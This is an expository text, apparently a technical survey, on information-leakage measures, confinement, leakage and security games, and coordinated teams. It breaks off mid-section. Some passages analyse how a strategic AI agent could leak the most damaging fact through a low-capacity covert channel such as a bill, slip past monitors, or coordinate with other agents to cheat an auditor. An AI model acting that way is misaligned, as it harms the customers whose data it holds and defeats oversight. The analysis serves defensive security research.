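| Measure | Before | Careless agent | Rounding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | | 0.75 bits | 1 bit |
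| Chance of guessing the exact cost | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Chance of guessing which half the cost is in | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Average gain if a right guess earns $10,000, a wrong one loses $10,000, and the rival may decline to guess | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

The firm therefore can't choose an agent until it knows what its rivals want, unless one agent is at least as safe as the other against every rival. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) reports that one system is at least as safe as another, for every gain function and every set of starting probabilities, exactly when somebody could produce the first system's output by processing the second's, without looking at the secret. Neither agent's output can be produced from the other's this way, so each is the worse choice against some rival.

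Shannon leakage is the least reliable guide to the risk of a correct guess. Suppose a secret has one well-known value half the time, and is otherwise equally likely to be any of 2^1000 other values. Its entropy is 501 bits, which seems very safe, but anyone who guesses the well-known value will be right half the time.

Bayes vulnerability has the opposite weakness and can miss information that matters. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability of cancer only to about 9%. The best guess is still "no cancer", so the Bayes vulnerability doesn't change, although a health insurer would presumably pay well for the result.

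### Ratios and differences

An analyst also has to decide how to compare vulnerability before and after. Alvim and colleagues use the example of a database that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. An attacker who wants the whole database improves its chance from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990. An attacker who is happy with any user's password improves its chance from 1/1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, but the first attacker still has no realistic hope and the second has succeeded completely. (An attacker who wants one particular user's password roughly doubles its chance, from 1/1,024 to about 1/506.)

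Differences can also mislead. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more serious than one from 0.4 to 0.7, but the difference is 0.3 in both cases. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. When the gains are in dollars, the difference is usually more useful because the attacker can compare it directly with the cost of the attack.

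### A service that hides data in its bill

These measures assume that the analyst knows which outputs the observer can see. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to guarantee this when a customer gives confidential data to a service that someone else owns. The service might do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Unlike bad work, a leak usually leaves no evidence in the results.

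The customer's system can fairly easily stop the service from remembering anything between jobs, sending messages, or writing to files that its owner can read. Leaks through the bill are harder to stop because the owner has to receive a copy. If the customer will accept any amount from $100.00 to $102.55, the service can choose among 256 amounts, so each bill can carry 8 bits of the customer's data. If the customer insists on whole dollars, only three amounts remain and each bill can carry at most about 1.6 bits, but twelve monthly bills can still carry 19 bits in total. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would leave a leak of "a few bits or tens of bits".

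Lampson proposed reducing this leakage to zero by masking, in which the customer determines everything the service sends out. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. It must refuse before it sees the data, because a later refusal could itself leak one bit.

Lampson counted the bill as a legitimate channel and kept the term "covert channel" for effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load that the service puts on a shared computer. Masking those effects can be inefficient, because the system may have to slow the service down or add pointless work. A more efficient alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. This guarantees that the total leakage in bits is at most the capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages.

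### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a guaranteed limit on how many bits a service leaks need not limit harm when the service and its owner are strategic agents. Such agents share expectations about the world, including Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for each party to expect the other to pick them. If one fact in the customer's data is obviously the most damaging, both agents can expect the message to be about that fact without ever agreeing on it, so the channel has to carry only the answer.

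Suppose a small firm gives an AI bookkeeper a file of 1,000 bits. The bookkeeper's owner also lends money. To protect the file, the firm's system allows bills of only $100 or $101. Only one bill is ever sent, so at most one bit can get out.

One firm in ten will default on a loan. The lender earns $1,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default, so without further information it lends to everyone and averages 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400 per firm. If the bill reveals a random bit of the file, such as whether some old invoice number is odd, the lender's estimate of the default risk hardly changes, so it still lends to everyone and averages $400. But if a $101 bill means "will default", the lender refuses every firm that would default and averages $900.

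Each message uses one binary digit, a thousandth of the file. The damaging message contains less information than the other, because the answer to a question that is "no" nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Detection is a limited safeguard here, since capable agents may be able to communicate in ways that a monitor misses.

The argument doesn't apply to every secret. If the file's only valuable content were a random 128-bit key, leaking one bit would still leave 2^127 candidates, and limiting capacity would work as engineers have assumed. Limiting capacity fails when revealing a single yes-or-no fact causes most of the harm. Schroeder de Witt's examples include a diagnosis, membership of a protected category, and whether somebody meets a security-sensitive criterion.

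### Three ways to restore the link between bits and harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, an analyst can still argue from a limit on leakage to a limit on harm by establishing any one of three facts:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared expectations they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

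An ordinary program meets the condition on the sender most easily, because it has no goal that would make it leak a credit score rather than any other part of the record. However, the owner of Lampson's service might have written it to steal data, and could program it to report likely defaults. The analyst therefore has to rule out a strategic author as well as a strategic program. A learned agent could report likely defaults without anyone having written that instruction, and reading its code would not reveal the behavior. Schroeder de Witt adds that such agents generally have no complete specification to check them against.

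Shared expectations are hard to rule out among agents that learned from similar data. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settle on the same conventions, and notes that the models' success seems to depend on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. Shared random numbers would help too. In the loan example, the lender might not know at first whether $100 or $101 means "will default". But if it sees the bills of many firms and nine in ten are for $100, it can guess that $101 signals default, the rarer outcome, and check that guess once a few loans have gone bad.

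The condition on capacity is too weak as it stands. A capacity below the entropy of a fact prevents the sender from transmitting that fact reliably, but the receiver may be able to act on an unreliable hint. Suppose the firm's system adds noise by switching the two bills at random, and that a refusal costs a firm $8,000 in lost business. The lender refuses a loan whenever the chance of default exceeds one in six:

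| What the lender learns from the bill | Capacity | Firms refused | Lender's average profit | Firms' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random bit of the file | 1 bit | None | $400 | $0 |
| "Will default", always correct | 1 bit | 10% | $900 | $800 |
| "Will default", switched one time in five | 0.28 bits | 26% | $620 | $2,080 |
| "Will default", switched two times in five | 0.03 bits | None | $400 | $0 |

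With one bill in five switched, the capacity is well below 0.47 bits, so the condition holds. Yet a $101 bill still implies a 31% chance of default, and the lender refuses everyone who receives one, now including many firms that would have repaid. Cutting the capacity by more than two-thirds has therefore increased the average harm to customers from $800 to $2,080.

When two bills in five are switched, a single $101 bill implies a 14% chance of default, and the lender ignores it. A second bill about the same fact, with independent noise, would undo this protection. Two $101 bills imply a 20% chance, so the lender would refuse the 18% of firms that received both.

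Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt uses a stricter standard, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. The loan figures support this stricter standard. The amount of noise needed depends on the receiver's payoffs and the number of messages, as well as the entropy of the fact. Choosing the noise when an attacker will adapt to it is itself a game, which Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) analyse in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*.

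### Is this only compression?

A sceptic could describe the whole mechanism as compression. The agents' shared expectations serve as a codebook that exists before the conversation starts, so the message needs to contain only one short entry. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description but replies that it misses the concern. Classical confinement already allowed the sender to use any code, but a strategic sender also chooses which information to preserve according to how much damage that information will do.

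The reply is correct, but it leaves a fairly modest claim. Shannon never meant his measures to track harm, and by 2012 gain functions could already measure the value of information separately from its quantity. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this and presents the argument as a reinterpretation of confinement, not a new theory of communication. On this account, the analyst in earlier work fixed the gain function in advance, whereas the agents now pick the most damaging fact themselves.

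Existing measures of leakage already allow for an agent's strategic choice of which fact to leak. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage using the largest factor by which the output raises the chance of guessing any function of the secret, including random functions. The measure therefore covers "will default" and any other fact an agent might select. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) proves that guessing functions of a secret and maximising gain functions are equivalent ways to describe the threat. The mistake Schroeder de Witt warns about is assuming that a leak of only a few bits does little damage.

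### What a limit on capacity guarantees about gain

The main theorem about gain functions appears to contradict the loan example, because under the theorem a channel of small capacity can produce only a small rise in any non-negative gain. The theorem uses Bayes capacity, which differs from Shannon's capacity. A table C represents the system, with a row for each secret x and a column for each output y, where C(x, y) is the probability of y given x. The Bayes capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of each column's largest entry.

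For any starting probabilities and any gain function without negative values, the sum is the most by which the output can multiply the observer's average gain. The proof takes one line:

Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x) ≤ Σ_y [max_x C(x, y)] × max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x).

The left side is the average gain after seeing the output. The right side replaces each C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column, which cannot decrease the total as long as no gain is negative. The right side then equals the sum of the column maxima multiplied by the original gain. This result is nicknamed the Miracle Theorem because it is so general.

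A bill with two possible amounts has two columns. No entry exceeds 1, so the sum is at most 2, and the bill can at most double any non-negative gain. This limit holds for every code and every fact the bookkeeper might choose, so a strategic sender can't exceed it.

The theorem is nevertheless compatible with Schroeder de Witt's argument, because doubling a probability can change it by a tiny amount or a large one. If the lender wants to guess a random 1,000-bit file, one bit raises its chance from 2^−1000 to 2^−999. If it wants the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, one bit raises its chance from ½ to 1. Both chances double, which is the most the theorem allows. Limiting the factor by which a leak can multiply the risk guarantees a low risk only if the risk was very low before the leak.

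The guarantee extends to secrets that the system never handles. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user whose password is one of the letters A, B and C and who has to change it to another of them. An onlooker then glimpses a letter that is not the new password. Half the time this letter is the old password, so the onlooker's chance of guessing the old one rises from ⅓ to ½, which matters if the user still has it on another account. The glimpse has three possible outcomes, each with a column maximum of ½. These add up to 1.5, so the glimpse can multiply any non-negative gain by at most 1.5. Alvim and colleagues prove that such a limit holds whatever correlations an attacker knows about, including any discovered later.

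The theorem's limit can fail when gains are negative, as they are when a loan goes bad. The lender's average profit rose from $400 to $900, a factor of 2.25, although the bill carried only one bit, which should allow a factor of at most 2. The analyst can remove the negative figure by adding $5,000 to whatever the lender gets from a firm that would default. This adds $500 to both averages, making them $900 and $1,400, and the factor drops to about 1.6. But the theorem then limits the lender's real average profit only to 2 × $900 − $500 = $1,300. This limit isn't useful, because even a lender with perfect foresight would average only $900.

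The theorem also concerns averages, which can hide a very revealing output. The careless negotiating agent's column maxima are ¼ for each of the eight costs and ¾ for revealing nothing. These add up to 2.75, so the agent multiplies a rival's gain by at most 2.75 on average. But when it reveals the cost, the rival's chance of guessing correctly rises from ⅛ to 1, a factor of 8. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) assesses each output separately, and *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) describes a second kind of capacity for the worst single output.

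An attacker's attitude to risk can also matter. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that the limit can fail for attackers that don't judge their prospects by a plain average. For example, a risk-averse attacker might average the square roots of its possible gains and then square the result. By that standard, one bit can improve its position up to fourfold.

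Using Shannon's capacity in the theorem is a more basic mistake. Suppose a service reveals the entire 1,000-bit file for one customer in a thousand, chosen at random, and nothing for the others. Its Shannon capacity is 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 bit, which would satisfy a one-bit allowance. But the service raises the chance of guessing a random file from 2^−1000 to slightly more than one in a thousand, a factor of about 2^990. The designer should therefore limit the number of different outputs, as the two-amount bill does, because n possible outputs cannot multiply a non-negative gain by more than n.

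For an analyst concerned with harm, the largest gap is that a gain function usually records what the attacker gains rather than what the victim loses. No firm lost a loan before the bookkeeper sent its bill, but afterwards the firms lost an average of $800 each. A limit on the factor by which losses grow can't restrict a rise from zero. Using the firms' losses as the gain function doesn't help, because it describes a lender that wants to hurt its customers. That lender could refuse every firm without any information, so the bill would add nothing to the harm. The bit is dangerous when the lender is rational, because it makes refusing certain firms profitable.

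For this reason, Schroeder de Witt proposes that security arguments also establish which actions remain possible after a leak and how much damage they could do. In the loan example, the firm could choose a bookkeeper whose owner neither lends money nor deals with lenders. The bill could still reveal the same bit, but its recipient would have no loan to refuse.

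## Choosing a defence when the attacker adapts

The lender in the bookkeeping example could only read the bill. Many attackers can also choose an input, such as a password to try, and watch how the system responds. The defender can keep several versions of the system and pick one at random for each run. Each side's best choice then depends on what the other side does.

*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) models this as a leakage game. The defender picks a version d and the attacker picks an input a. Each pair determines a table C_da of the probability of every output for every secret. The attacker's payoff is the vulnerability of the secret after the attacker sees the output, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. In the examples below, the secret is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and vulnerability is the attacker's chance of guessing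 it.

### A program and its opposite

In the central example, version 0 outputs the secret bit if the attacker's input is 0 and the opposite bit if the input is 1. Version 1 does the reverse. The attacker knows its own input, so if it also knows which version ran, it can work out the secret. The payoff is therefore 1 for all four combinations of version and input. In an ordinary game, a mix of actions that each have a payoff of 1 also has a payoff of 1, so the defender's strategy would make no difference.

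But if the defender picks the version by tossing a fair coin and hides how it landed, both outputs are equally likely whatever the secret is, and the attacker is right only half the time. The defender knows how the coin landed and can still decode the output. This is the same method as the coin-toss cipher in the first section.

If the defender runs version 0 with probability p, the attacker is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and falls to ½ in the middle. The payoff is therefore convex in the defender's mix, which means that a mix never leaks more than the average of its parts. Alvim and colleagues prove this for every continuous and convex measure of vulnerability V. If δ(d) is the probability of version d, then for each input a,

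V(Σ_d δ(d) C_da) ≤ Σ_d δ(d) V(C_da).

The left side describes an attacker who sees only the output, and the right side describes one who also sees which version ran. The second attacker can't do worse, because it can ignore the extra information.

Convexity breaks a basic assumption of expected-utility theory, that someone who prefers one option to another will still prefer it after each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose a faulty copy of version 0 gives the wrong output 10% of the time. On its own, it leaks less than a working copy, since the attacker is right 90% of the time instead of always. Mixed evenly with version 1, it leaks more than a working copy would, because its errors upset the balance between the two versions and the attacker is right 55% of the time instead of 50%. A defender who adds noise to one version without adjusting the mix can therefore make the system leak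 more.

To find an equilibrium, the analyst needs the full output tables, not just the payoff for each pair of choices. An equilibrium always exists because the payoff is convex in the defender's mix and linear in the attacker's, which is all that John von Neumann's minimax theorem requires. The payoff is linear in the attacker's mix because the attacker knows its own input.

### Who moves first and what the attacker sees

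The result also depends on whether one side sees the other's choice before making its own, and whether the attacker knows which version ran when it reads the output. Alvim and colleagues compare the possibilities using two other programs. Version 0 multiplies the secret by the attacker's input. Version 1 outputs the opposite of the secret, except that when the input is 1 it outputs the secret itself a third of the time. The attacker's chances of guessing the secret, if it knows the version, are:

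| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Version 1 | 1 | ⅔ |

With best play on both sides, the chances become:

| | Defender moves first | Simultaneous moves | Attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version visible | 1 | 4/5 | ⅔ |
| Version hidden | 5/7 | 5/7 | ½ |

If the attacker sees the version before choosing its input, it picks the input that exposes the secret. If both sides move simultaneously and the attacker sees the version only afterwards, the defender does best to run version 0 with probability 2/5, which gives the attacker 4/5 for either input. Hiding the version lowers this to 5/7, with the defender running version 0 with probability 4/7. The attacker must also randomise, choosing input 0 with probability 4/7. When the version is hidden, moving first doesn't hurt the defender, because the attacker can't react to a random choice it doesn't see, as with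 the patrols in the earlier Stackelberg game.

Alvim and colleagues prove that in every leakage game, leakage never rises as one moves right along a row of the second table or down a column. They find no general order between hiding the version with simultaneous moves and letting the defender see the attacker's input first with a visible version. In this game the second is better for the defender, because the attacker guesses the secret with probability ⅔ rather than 5/7. But if version 1 always output the opposite of the secret, the attacker would be certain to guess it under the second arrangement and would have a ⅔ chance under the first. A designer who can implement only one of the two protections therefore has to calculate the leakage under each.

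The bottom right cell combines them. Against input 0, the defender should always run version 0, which then outputs 0 whatever the secret is. Against input 1, it should run version 0 a quarter of the time, so that the output matches the secret with probability ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. A defender that sees the input can therefore reveal nothing about the secret, while one that must fix its mix in advance has to compromise by running version 0 with probability 4/7. Against input 1, the defender still has to choose the version at random and hide the choice even though it knows the attacker's move, whereas in an ordinary game a player who has seen the other's move never needs to randomise.

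Alvim and colleagues also claim that the defender must toss the coin after seeing the input. They calculate that if the defender instead chooses at random beforehand among plans that name a version for every input, the attacker's chance can't fall below 4/7. This appears to be a slip. The defender can choose "always run version 0" with probability ¼, and "run version 0 for input 0 and version 1 for input 1" with probability ¾. That produces exactly the two mixes above and a chance of ½. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, correctly treated the two methods as equivalent. The defender can toss the coin before or after seeing the input, as long as the mix can depend on the input.

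### Computing the best mix

When the attacker sees the version, payoffs average in the ordinary way and linear programming finds the equilibrium. For hidden versions, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), in *Information Leakage Games*, a longer paper with the same title as the first, reduce the problem to minimising one function,

f(δ) = max over a of V(Σ_d δ(d) C_da),

which is the leakage from the attacker's best input against the mix δ. This function is convex but can have sharp corners, where it has no single slope, so they use a method that tolerates corners:

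1. Start with every version equally likely.
2. Find the attacker's best input against the current mix.
3. Move the probabilities in the direction that reduces the leakage from that input, by a step proportional to 0.1/√k in round k.
4. Replace the result with the nearest set of probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Stop when the leakage is within a chosen margin of a lower bound that the method also calculates.

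In the example with the two tables, an even mix gives the attacker a 0.75 chance with input 0 and a 0.67 chance with input 1. The first round therefore counters input 0 by raising the probability of version 0 from 0.5 to 0.525, which lowers the attacker's best chance to about 0.74. Later rounds move the probability of version 0 toward 4/7. The steps shrink so that the mix doesn't keep jumping back and forth across the best point.

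The method finds the defender's mix but not the attacker's, which requires a separate calculation. Linear programming would give an exact answer for many measures, but Alvim and colleagues found it much slower in their experiments because it needs so many constraints. They acknowledge their method may be impractical when either side has very many actions.

They had already applied the approach to a password checker in the 2018 study of visible and hidden choice. The checker compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, so the time it takes reveals how many bits matched. Always comparing every bit removes this clue but is slower. A third option is to stop early but compare the bits in a random, hidden order. In the example, the password has three bits, and the likeliest of the eight possibilities has a probability of 44%. After one attempt, the attacker's best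 chance of knowing the password is:

| Checker | Attacker's best chance | Average bits compared |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, stops early | 93% | 1.75 |
| Random hidden order, stops early | 66% | 1.75 |
| Compares every bit | 66% | 3 |

Against an attacker's best single attempt, the random order is as safe as comparing every bit. An attacker who tries the likeliest password is either accepted or left with a next-likeliest candidate that adds another 22 percentage points, which brings the leak to 66% even without timing the checker. Alvim and colleagues present the random order as a compromise because comparing every bit leaks only 44% for one particular guess, but an attacker wouldn't make that guess. The random order also saves many comparisons for long passwords, since the early-stopping checkers compare just under two bits on average if the password or the guess is uniformly random.

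### Schedules that reveal themselves

Leakage games treat the defender's random choice as either hidden or visible, but an attacker who watches a guarded area usually sees part of it. Suppose two guards protect four gates, and each gate should have a guard on half of all days. The attacker gains $1,000 if an attack succeeds, loses $1,000 if it fails, and can choose not to attack. Without further information, an attacker would break even on average.

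The defender's simplest schedule is to toss a coin each morning and send the guards either to gates 1 and 2 or to gates 3 and 4. An attacker who can watch gate 1, but can attack only one of the other three, then knows where both guards are and earns $1,000 every day. If the defender instead picks one of the six possible pairs of gates at random, each gate still has a guard half the time. But when the attacker sees a guard at gate 1, each of the other gates is unguarded with probability ⅔, so an attack on one is worth $333 on average. When gate 1 is empty, the other gates are too well guarded to be worth attacking. The attacker's average earnings therefore fall to $167 a day.

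Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018) call this problem the curse of correlation in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*. In their example, two rangers patrol four areas of a reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and three patrol plans produce the desired average coverage. A poacher can always find an unguarded area by watching one area in the morning. If a ranger is there, the rangers must be following the third plan, which leaves two known areas empty in the afternoon. If not, they are following the first or second plan, and both leave the bottom left area empty.

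No schedule completely avoids correlation between gates. If gate 1 has a guard, the other three gates share one guard, and if it doesn't, they share two, so seeing whether gate 1 is guarded must change the odds at some other gate. Xu and colleagues prove the general result for any target that is guarded on some days but not all, if the defender always uses all its guards. Standard scheduling algorithms make the correlation worse because they mix only a few plans to save computation.

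The curse extends beyond physical patrols. If an auditor inspects two of four AI agents each day, the agents could tell one another who has already been inspected, and those who haven't could judge whether it was safe to cheat.

### The most random schedule with the same coverage

Xu and colleagues keep the coverage from the solution to the ordinary security game and change only how the schedule achieves it. Let x_i be the desired probability that target i has a guard, and let p_S be the probability of the plan that guards the set of targets S. They choose the probabilities p_S that maximise the entropy −Σ p_S log p_S, while requiring the probabilities of the plans that guard each target i to add up to x_i. For the four gates, this gives the even draw from six pairs, with an entropy of 2.6 bits instead of 1.

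The number of plans usually grows exponentially, so a computer can't list the probability of each one. Instead, it draws one plan at a time with the right probability. It can do this efficiently exactly when it can efficiently compute a weighted count of all the plans, which is intractable in general, even with only two time periods. Xu and colleagues give efficient methods for two useful cases. With a small, fixed number of patrollers, the program works forward through time and adds up the ways the patrollers could have reached each combination of positions. For air marshals on round trips, it counts only pairings of outward and return flights that don't cross when both are listed in order of time. For other cases, they offer a faster heuristic that builds the coverage from a different random set of plans on each run.

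The main experiments averaged results over 20 randomly generated zero-sum games. In one experiment, two patrollers covered nine areas over nine periods, and the attacker watched some areas in the first period and attacked in the last. Even when the attacker watched six of the nine areas, the maximum-entropy schedule kept its gains close to what it could earn without watching. The standard algorithm did worse as the attacker watched more areas. In games with 100 flights, the standard algorithm used an average of 53 different plans and the heuristic used 2,199, while 100,000 draws from the maximum-entropy schedule produced 99,997 different plans.

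The patrol results are favourable partly because the attacker had to wait. Xu and colleagues found that the link between a patroller's first and later positions weakens over time, so an attacker who can strike one period after watching should learn more than one who must wait eight periods.

In separate tests with 20 targets and six patrollers, an exact algorithm beat maximum entropy when the defender knew exactly which target the attacker watched and planned for it. The exact algorithm did worse when the defender's beliefs were wrong, or when the attacker had planted a false belief to draw guards away from its real target. It also handled only 25 to 30 targets, while the maximum-entropy method and the heuristic handled 300 within two minutes. Maximum entropy is the safer choice when the defender can only guess what the attacker sees, although it treats all uncertainty alike and guarantees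 no particular limit on harm.

### What the defender must know and hide

The best mix depends on how likely each secret is. In the example with the two tables, suppose the secret is 1 with probability 0.8 instead of ½. The defender should then run version 0 about 77% of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 85%. If the defender keeps the old mix of 4/7, that rate can reach 89%.

A defender without reliable prior probabilities can use differential privacy to measure leakage instead. The 2020 paper defines leakage as the smallest ε for which changing the secret never multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε. An even mix of the program and its opposite has an ε of 0, and a three-to-one mix has an ε of ln 3, about 1.1. This measure doesn't require prior probabilities, but it depends only on the worst output. In the example with the two tables, every mix fixed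 in advance allows some output that reveals the secret, so ε is infinite for all of them and can't help the defender choose between them.

The attacker's gains matter as much as the prior, and a zero-sum game assumes that they equal the defender's losses. The two differed in the loan example, where switching one bill in five cut the lender's gain but raised the firms' losses. A defender that minimised the attacker's payoff would have chosen that noise over none, leaving its customers worse off.

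The defender must also keep its coin toss hidden, which is difficult if the versions take different amounts of time to run. When the two versions are a program and its opposite, an attacker who identifies the version in one run in ten is right 55% of the time instead of 50%, and one who always identifies it is always right.

Anyone who watches the system for long enough can learn the mix, but this alone does no harm because the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows it. Running the same secret through the system more than once is dangerous, and Alvim and colleagues leave that case to future work. With the 4/7 mix and a new draw each time, an attacker who tries input 0 three times raises its chance of guessing the secret from 71% to 91%.

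The password checker fails in the same way. With a random order, the average time for a wrong guess depends on how many bits are wrong. If 32 of 64 bits are wrong, the checker compares 65/33 ≈ 1.97 bits on average, and correcting one wrong bit raises this to 65/32 ≈ 2.03. An attacker could change one bit of its guess, repeat the guess thousands of times to see whether the average rose or fell, and move on to the next bit. Locking the account after ten failed attempts would stop this attack, but a better mix would not.

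## Coordinating a team while an adversary watches

A defence that needs several agents to move together is harder to randomise than one run by a lone defender. A lone defender can toss a coin and keep the result secret, but every agent in a team has to know the result without the attacker learning it.

Suppose a port has two gates, and a smuggler sends a van through one of them every night. Searching a van takes two guards, and the port has only two. The smuggler guesses which gate the guards are at and uses the other, so the guards seize the van only if they both choose the same gate and the smuggler guesses wrong.

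If the guards choose a gate by tossing a shared coin that the smuggler can't see, they always stand together and seize half the vans. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they choose the same gate only half the time, and the smuggler avoids that gate on half of those nights, so they seize a quarter of the vans. Biasing the separate coins can't improve on this. If the guards choose gate 1 with probabilities p and q, a smuggler who knows p and q picks the gate where the guards are less likely to be together, so they seize the van with probability min(pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)). The product of the two terms is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller term is at most 1/4.

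Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Dicey Games* that the result depends on who commits first. If the smuggler had to fix its probabilities first and the guards knew them, both guards could go to the van's likelier gate and win at least half the time without any coin. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, committing first is no disadvantage in a zero-sum game between two players who can randomise freely. But the theorem requires that each side can mix any two of its plans, and guards with separate coins can't mix "both at gate 1" with "both at gate 2" without sometimes going to different gates.

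### How much a team can lose

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the standard solution for teams without a shared coin. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, teammates with identical payoffs agree in advance on separate random strategies that maximise their average payoff against the adversary's best reply. This is the best Nash equilibrium for the team, and others can be far worse. For example, if both guards stand at gate 1 every night, the adversary uses another gate and they never seize anything. This is still an equilibrium because one guard can't search a van, so neither gains by moving alone.

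A designer who tunes one agent at a time can get stuck in the same way. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) tested a method that repeatedly improves one teammate's strategy while holding the others fixed. It came close to the best known solutions when restarted from several random strategies, but they prove that it can stay at a payoff of zero if every teammate starts with a fixed move. Finding the exact equilibrium is hard in general. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats such a team as one player with imperfect recall, who chooses for each teammate in turn and forgets the earlier choices. If the teammates share a coin, the team is equivalent to an ordinary single player, and linear programming finds its best plan.

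Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's payoff with a shared coin divided by its payoff in the team-maxmin equilibrium. For the two guards it is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. With n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, they prove that the price is at most m^(n−2) and that some games reach this bound. A larger port would reach it. If the port had ten gates and a search took five guards, guards who shared a random choice would seize one van in ten, while guards who chose separately would seize one in 100,000, a factor of 10⁴.

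The proof of the upper bound on what the team loses without a shared coin starts from the best plan that uses one. That plan gives each combination of moves a probability p(a) and guarantees the team v. Without the coin, one teammate plays each of its moves as often as the plan does. Each of the other n − 2 teammates picks evenly among the moves that the plan ever assigns to it, of which there are at most m. Every combination then comes up with probability at least p(a)/m^(n−2). If no payoff is negative, the team gets at least v/m^(n−2) whatever the adversary does.

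The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If the guards earned 2 for a seizure and 1 for a failure, they would average 1.5 with a shared coin and 1.25 without one, so the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2 even though nothing at the port had changed. A designer deciding whether to pay for a shared coin should therefore look at the difference between the two averages, measured in money.

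In games with random payoffs, the loss is much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 such games of each size, with payoffs between 0 and 1. With three players, the average price settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even with five players. These results are weak evidence about security, though. In a large table of payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, teammates who move at random average about ½, and no team can get more than 1, so the price can't be much above 2. That limit doesn't apply to the port, where a mismatch earns nothing. Among the structured games the researchers tried, the exception was Bertrand oligopoly, a model of price competition, in which correlation apparently mattered more as the number of actions grew.

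Many real systems fall between these extremes because a failure to coordinate causes only a partial loss. In *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) study teams that send traffic across a network while opponents raise the cost of some roads but can't close them. The price then grows only in proportion to the number of agents or the size of the network's narrowest cut, whichever is smaller. In one of their examples, a team pays once for each road it uses, so its members save by travelling together. With five agents, ten separate roads and a high extra toll on one of them, agents who choose separately use 4.1 different roads on average. This makes the price 4.1, compared with 10,000 in the port example of the same size.

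### Partial substitutes for a shared coin

Sometimes only some teammates may share randomness. Suppose a search at the two-gate port takes three guards. They seize an eighth of the vans if each flips a separate coin, a quarter if two of them share a coin, and half if all three share one.

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini consider the case where every pair of guards shares a hidden random number between 0 and 1, but all three guards have no number in common. The best plan sends a guard to gate 1 if both of its numbers are at least α, and to gate 2 otherwise. All three meet at gate 1 if all the numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They meet at gate 2 if at least two numbers are below α, which has probability 3α²(1 − α) + α³. These probabilities are equal when α is about 0.347, and the guards then seize about 27.8% of vans. That is only slightly better than giving one pair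 a shared coin and the other pairs nothing, so a designer who can add one more secret should give it to all three guards.

A patient team can also do without a shared coin if failed attempts do no harm. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that must get either one of them through a guarded door. In each round the opponent scans one robot. A scanned robot that tries to cross has to go back, but if both try at once, they break and the team loses for good. With a shared coin, the robots can pick one to try each round, and they succeed after two rounds on average. Without one, each robot can try with a small probability ε in every round, and the team then succeeds with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 0.01, the team succeeds 99% of the time but needs 100 rounds on average. Deciding whether a team can get arbitrarily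 close to certain success without a shared coin is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case.

Communicating during play helps a team more than any shared coin does. If a lookout at the two-gate port sees which gate the van is approaching and can radio the two guards in time, they seize every van. With a shared coin but no radio, they still seize only half. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) uses a spy like this lookout to show that the loss from not communicating can grow without limit in larger games. In the random games tested, the loss was again very small.

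### Playing well with too little randomness

Even a coin known to the whole team may not supply enough hidden randomness for every round. To see how much is needed, suppose one guard can now search a van alone. The guard earns 1 for choosing the van's gate and 0 otherwise, so the game is matching pennies.

Let J(h) be the most that a player can secure in one round using a random strategy with an entropy of at most h bits:

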